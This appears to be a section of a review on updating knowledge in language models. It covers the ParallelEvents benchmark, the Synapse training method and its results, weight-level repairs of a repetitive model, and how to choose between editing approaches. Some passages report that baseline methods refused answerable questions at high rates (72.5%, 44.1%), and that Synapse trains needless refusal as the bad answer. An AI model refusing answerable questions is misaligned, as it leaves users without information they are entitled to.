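Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* that false edits make an unfair test because they contradict too much else that a model knows. If an edit moves the United Kingdom to Oceania, for example, it is unclear whether England can still play in the European football championship. Real changes in the world avoid this problem, but newer models soon learn them in ordinary training.

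The ParallelEvents benchmark consists of invented events set between 2030 and 2035, such as elections, World Cups and typhoons. Language models generated the events from Wikidata's structure, and people checked them for consistency, editing about 35% of the entities. Some questions require a single fact, and others require linking about three facts on average. Causal questions cover consequences that the data doesn't state, such as a typhoon's effect on the local economy.

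Synapse, their training method, has two stages. GPT-4.1 first writes news articles of about 1,000 words on each event, and the model trains on them as ordinary text. GPT-4.1 also writes questions, each with a good answer y⁺ that includes the reasoning, and a bad answer y⁻. The bad answer may be outdated, invented or a needless refusal. For questions with no known answer, refusing is the good answer. The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, whose loss is

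L = log(1 + exp(−βm)), where m = log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))

Here p₀ is the model before this stage, p is the model during training, and β is a constant. The margin m measures how far training has moved the model towards the good answer and away from the bad one, and the loss falls as m grows. Another term rewards the good answer directly. Half of the examples come from a general dataset, to preserve the model's other abilities.

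The training questions use different relations from the test questions, so the model apparently has to learn many of the tested facts from the articles. This training uses far more text than an ordinary edit. For 542 facts, GPT-4.1 wrote about 235,000 words of articles and 28,000 question examples, or about 430 words and 52 examples per fact.

With those 542 facts, Synapse answered 73.7% of questions correctly on Llama 3.1 8B, 64.9% on Olmo 3 7B and 79.1% on Gemma 3 4B. The best existing methods, which put facts in the prompt, averaged 63.3%, 57.7% and 53.7%. Methods that retrieve facts by following links in a knowledge graph averaged 17.1%, because they often failed to find the right facts and refused to answer 72.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on the generated questions and good answers reached 12.0%.

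The prompt methods were better at direct recall, scoring 90.9% on single-fact questions. Synapse often got exact numbers wrong, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Synapse's advantage came mainly from causal questions, where the prompt methods scored 32.7% and refused to answer 44.1% of the time. Part of the gain may therefore come from teaching the model to answer instead of refusing. Common sense may also be enough to answer some causal questions, since the marker required only one relevant cause and the right trend.

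Adding ten retrieved facts to the prompt removed most of Synapse's numerical errors and gave the best overall results. Increasing the number of facts from 542 to 1,536 lowered Synapse's accuracy by 1.2%, compared with an average of 10.1% for the other methods. Synapse reduced general knowledge more in Olmo than in Llama. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Olmo's score fell from 40.9% to 37.4% and Llama's from 44.5% to 43.8%.

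Zheng and colleagues also tried Synapse on 100 false edits from a corrected version of MQuAKE. Training helped it answer 77% of unseen questions that depended on the edits, compared with 33% for GWalk, a graph-based retrieval method. But training also made the edits less contained, and on questions they should not affect, Synapse scored 52% and GWalk 67%.

### Repairing behaviour without adding facts

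A small change to a model's weights can also greatly improve its performance by letting it use abilities it already has. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT had GPT-6 Astra examine the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports that Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the outputs of two feed-forward blocks. Astra removed that direction from part of each block by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and the model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, the best score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*. Kundu then gave the Qwen model to Claude Opus 5.5, which raised its score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1% by adjusting only the output stage. These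 repairs aren't evidence that an editor can insert facts with equally few changes.

### Choosing an approach

Access to the weights often determines which method to use. Someone who uses a model only through a company's service can add text to the prompt, but cannot run ROME or attach GRACE to a layer. Some companies also offer fine-tuning, though the customer may be unable to choose which layers it changes.

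If the weights are accessible, the choice of method depends more on how often edits arrive than on how many there are. A handful of facts can go into every prompt. A larger collection needs retrieval, which keeps the prompt short, but the right fact becomes harder to find as the collection grows. Fine-tuning suits large collections that change occasionally, such as once a month, because it can revisit every fact. Retrieval suits facts that change daily or may need to be withdrawn, because deleting a sentence is easier than undoing a change to the weights.

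Retrieval adds time to every question, including those unrelated to any edit. Training LocFT-BF on 3,000 facts takes about 810 seconds, so if retrieval adds half a second per question, editing would save time overall after 1,620 questions. A busy service could reach that number within minutes, but a specialist tool answering 20 questions a day would take nearly three months. A model running on a phone may also have little room for a longer prompt or a separate retriever.

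Retrieved text is the safest choice for direct questions about exact names, dates and numbers. If users will ask about a fact's consequences, the model needs either training on examples that use the fact, as in Synapse and CaKE, or a retriever that can find every fact the answer depends on. Synapse worked best with retrieval added. Generating hundreds of words of training text per fact is hard to justify for a footballer's new club, but may be worthwhile for an election result that affects many other answers.

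Specialised weight editors therefore have a fairly narrow role. They make most sense when many separate facts arrive in a steady stream, each must take effect at once, and neither slower answers nor repeated training on old edits is acceptable. UltraEdit and StableEdit fit these conditions best, as long as users mostly ask for the edited facts directly.
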